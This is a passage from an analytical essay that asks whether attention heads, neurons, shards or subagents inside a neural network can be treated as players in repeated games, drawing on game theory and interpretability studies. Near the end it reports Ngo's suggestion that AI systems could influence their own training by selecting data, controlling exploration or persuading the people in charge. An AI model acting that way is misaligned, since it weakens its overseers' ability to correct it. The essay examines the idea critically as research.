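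Cooperation becomes possible if the short-run player moves first and the long-run player can reply within the same round. The long-run player then copies the short-run player's move, so with the payoffs above, a short-run player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The long-run player forgoes the payoff of 5 to keep later short-run players cooperating, which again requires a δ of at least 0.5. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that everyone who acts has observed all previous play.

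A transformer also has a fixed order of moves within each forward pass, because earlier layers run first. The order is favourable when the short-lived component is in an earlier layer than the long-lived one, and unfavourable when it is in a later layer. This is only an analogy, because Fudenberg and colleagues had in mind players with clear payoffs, such as manufacturers with a reputation for quality.

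*Dynastic Repeated Games* comes closer to describing a role with changing occupants. It models games between entities that outlive any individual, and suggests that some firms are "placeholders" for successive owners or managers. The name-mover role in Pythia-160M resembles such a firm in one respect, since the model's performance stayed steady as heads gained and lost the role. Old and new heads can also overlap in the role, as heads 15.2 and 13.7 did in Pythia-1B.

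The role meets the theorem's requirements for continuity and overlap, but there is no evidence that its occupants have the knowledge or the incentives that the theorem needs for cooperation. A firm's new manager can read its contracts and learn how its partners have behaved. A head that takes over a role has weights shaped by the whole of training, but the studies that tracked these replacements did not test whether the weights preserve any record of how other heads behaved. Kandori's agents also cooperate to protect their own later payoffs, and nothing in ordinary training makes a head worse off when it loses a role.

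### What a component can observe

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. This does not by itself rule out a repeated game, because a strategy is a fixed rule that specifies an action for every possible history. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a strategy for the fourth round specifies what a player would do after mutual cooperation, then a defection by one player, and then a defection by both. Grim trigger is also a fixed rule, but the action it prescribes changes after a defection. An attention head with fixed weights could likewise respond to what happened earlier in a conversation.

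An attention head can observe only some of what other components did. When it reads the residual stream at an earlier position, it gets the outputs of earlier layers but has no direct access to what heads in its own layer or later layers did there. Their past actions can affect it only through the words the model generated, and many components jointly produce each word.

The record also ends with the conversation. The next conversation starts with the same weights and new text, so a component cannot respond to the previous one unless someone copies its text across. Components persist between conversations, but any game between them would start over.

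A component can depend on earlier text without behaving strategically. An induction head, for example, responds to earlier text whenever it completes a repeated phrase. Self-repair looks more like a response to another component, but the downstream units that Ahmad and colleagues measured followed a roughly linear rule within a single forward pass. To find something like grim trigger, researchers would need a component whose contribution changes because of what another component did several tokens earlier, even when the text is the same.

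During training, the weights do change, and each head's update depends on what the other heads currently do. In plain gradient descent, the update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η ∂L/∂θᵢ

where θᵢ stands for the weights of head i, η is the learning rate and L is the model's loss on the current batch of text. The weights reflect past updates, but the rule does not consult a history of which head did what. Adam adds running averages of past gradients, which are a kind of memory, though not a record of other heads' conduct.

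The rule also gives no weight to later rounds. Punishing another head would mean raising the loss now to get a better outcome later, and gradient descent has no term that rewards this. If we interpret the updates as a player's choices, the discount factor is effectively 0, so the condition δp ≥ 0.5 fails however long the component survives. Reinforcement learning often includes a discount factor, but it usually applies to the whole agent's rewards within an episode.

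### Players who only receive credit

Many researchers already describe neurons and heads as players, but often in a different sense. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) use a cooperative game to divide the credit for a network's output among its units. They disable different combinations of units, measure the output each time, and calculate each unit's Shapley value, its average contribution across the possible combinations.

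Suppose a network's accuracy is 50% without units A and B, 70% with A alone, 60% with B alone and 90% with both. Adding A gains 20 points when B is absent and 30 when B is present, so A's Shapley value is 25 points. B's is 15 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the full gain of 40 points.

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to the 256 experts in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. An expert is a subnetwork that the model can select for a particular token. Removing one expert in the first layer reduced average accuracy on their tasks by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%. Removing all the other experts in that layer made little difference. The method is useful for finding important units, but the units make no choices. The researcher decides which ones take part, and the payoff is the performance of the whole network.

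*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) treats attention heads as members of coalitions. It records the positions to which each head attends most strongly and measures how varied they are, both for single heads and for small groups. It then calculates each group's Harsanyi dividend, the part of the group's value that its smaller subgroups do not explain. A head's score is its own value plus half of its dividends with every other head:

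φᵢ = Δ({i}) + ½ Σⱼ Δ({i, j})

The method prunes the heads with the lowest scores. The paper links this to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its own action alone, and argues that removing a low-scoring head disturbs the equilibrium only slightly. But the value in this game is a statistic of attention patterns, so a high score does not show that a head has an interest in attending to varied positions.

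### Separate costs under one loss

*Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) applied game theory to the internal structure of backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients. It suggested that game theory may suit interacting algorithms better than the humans for whom it was developed. Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, pursue a similar idea for attention heads. They assign each head a share πᵢ of the model's prediction loss and add a cost for the size of the head's own weights:

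Cᵢ = πᵢ × prediction loss + (α/2)‖θᵢ‖²

They prove that this is a weighted potential game, meaning that one function Φ tracks every head's incentives:

∇ᵢCᵢ = πᵢ∇ᵢΦ

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the weights of head i. The function Φ is the prediction loss plus the costs of all the heads' weights, each divided by that head's share. A small change to one head that lowers Φ therefore also lowers that head's own cost. Under a smoothness assumption, gradient descent on Φ approaches what Chakrabarti and Balachundar call local Nash equilibria, points where no head can reduce its own cost by a small change to its weights.

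Players can still be in conflict when their game has a potential function. The prisoner's dilemma above has one, with a value of 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. Whenever a player switches, its payoff changes by the same amount as this value. Players who always move towards a higher value end up in mutual defection, because nothing in the process punishes past behaviour. The theorem about heads likewise concerns the equilibrium of a single-round game, even though training takes many steps to approach it.

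The separate costs also come from the researchers, who fix the shares πᵢ in advance. If each head's cost were Φ instead, gradient descent on Φ would produce the same training run, but the heads would have identical payoffs and nothing to bargain over. We therefore cannot tell from training which set of payoffs is right. The "coopetition" between strategies in Singh and colleagues' small transformers has the same limitation, because both strategies reduce one shared loss.

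Chakrabarti and Balachundar argue that ordinary training doesn't penalize attention heads for duplicating one another's work or making correlated errors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with extra penalties meant to reduce both. Its scores on six hallucination tests were about 8% better on average than after ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no change on tests of knowledge. This is some evidence that the penalties help, but one can explain the benefit as less redundancy between heads without assuming that heads have interests.

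They also report that the heads formed four coalitions and that coupling grew more within coalitions than between them. However, they identified the coalitions by clustering the heads by their coupling at the end of training, so pairs within a cluster were likely to have strong final coupling. This makes the reported increase weaker evidence than it seems.

A network can have units with separate payoffs if researchers design it that way. In *Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention for Error-Backpropagation-Like Training* (2023), each neuron's payoff is the size of its outgoing weights, but it controls only its incoming weights. Neurons in the last layer have no outgoing weights, so their payoff depends on reducing the model's loss instead. This meets the condition of separate payoffs far better than ordinary training does. But each neuron's strategy is a best response to the other neurons'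 current behaviour and does not reward or punish what they did in earlier rounds.

### Learned drives as players

Shard theory offers a more promising source of payoffs. In a summary of the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 explain that when a shard's influence leads to reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that implement it, so the shard becomes more likely to activate in similar situations. They suggest that negotiation between sophisticated shards might explain why people act against their better judgement or change their values after moral reflection.

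In reinforcement learning, a shard can also affect how strong other shards later become, because an agent's behaviour determines which experiences it learns from. If one shard steers the agent away from a situation, the shards that would have been active there are not reinforced. Components of a Pythia model had no such influence in pretraining, because the order of the text was fixed in advance. The case for treating parts of a network as players is therefore stronger for agents trained by reinforcement learning than for the models that most of the evidence on persistence comes from.

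Critics object that shard theory doesn't define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding one in a network. Many shards may also be little more than learned reactions to particular situations. A habit can keep an agent away from sweet shops, and so weaken a taste for sweets, without representing that taste as an opponent or planning to defeat it. A player needs a payoff that guides its choices, and a shard strengthened by reward does not necessarily pursue future strength.

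In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo also discusses the objection that gradient descent may change subagents without their consent. Ngo replies that AI systems could eventually influence their own training, for example by selecting the data, controlling how they explore, or persuading the people in charge. But these are abilities of a capable agent as a whole, and it is unclear how one subagent could use them against another.

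The other objection is that no outside authority enforces agreements between subagents, and earlier versions of an agent may be too limited to predict whether their successors will keep those agreements. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its predecessors' commitments has no reason to expect its successors to keep its own. Kandori's agents also rely on how their successors behave, but they overlap with those successors and can lose payoffs while they are still playing. Earlier and later versions of a network do not overlap in this way.

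Lee and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown payoffs by defining a subagent's payoff as the logarithm of the probability that its distribution assigns to the outcome. They prove that, with these payoffs, merging subagents by a weighted average can never make every member strictly better off. The weighted product they use instead can do this, but only when there are at least three possible outcomes.

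These results show when a merger would benefit all its members, but not that a trained network contains such members. Lee and colleagues ask in what sense a probability distribution can count as an agent. To show that subagents play a repeated game, researchers would have to find two of them in a trained network and change how one acts. They could then test whether the other later changes its behaviour in a way that serves its own payoff, even when this raises the model's overall loss.
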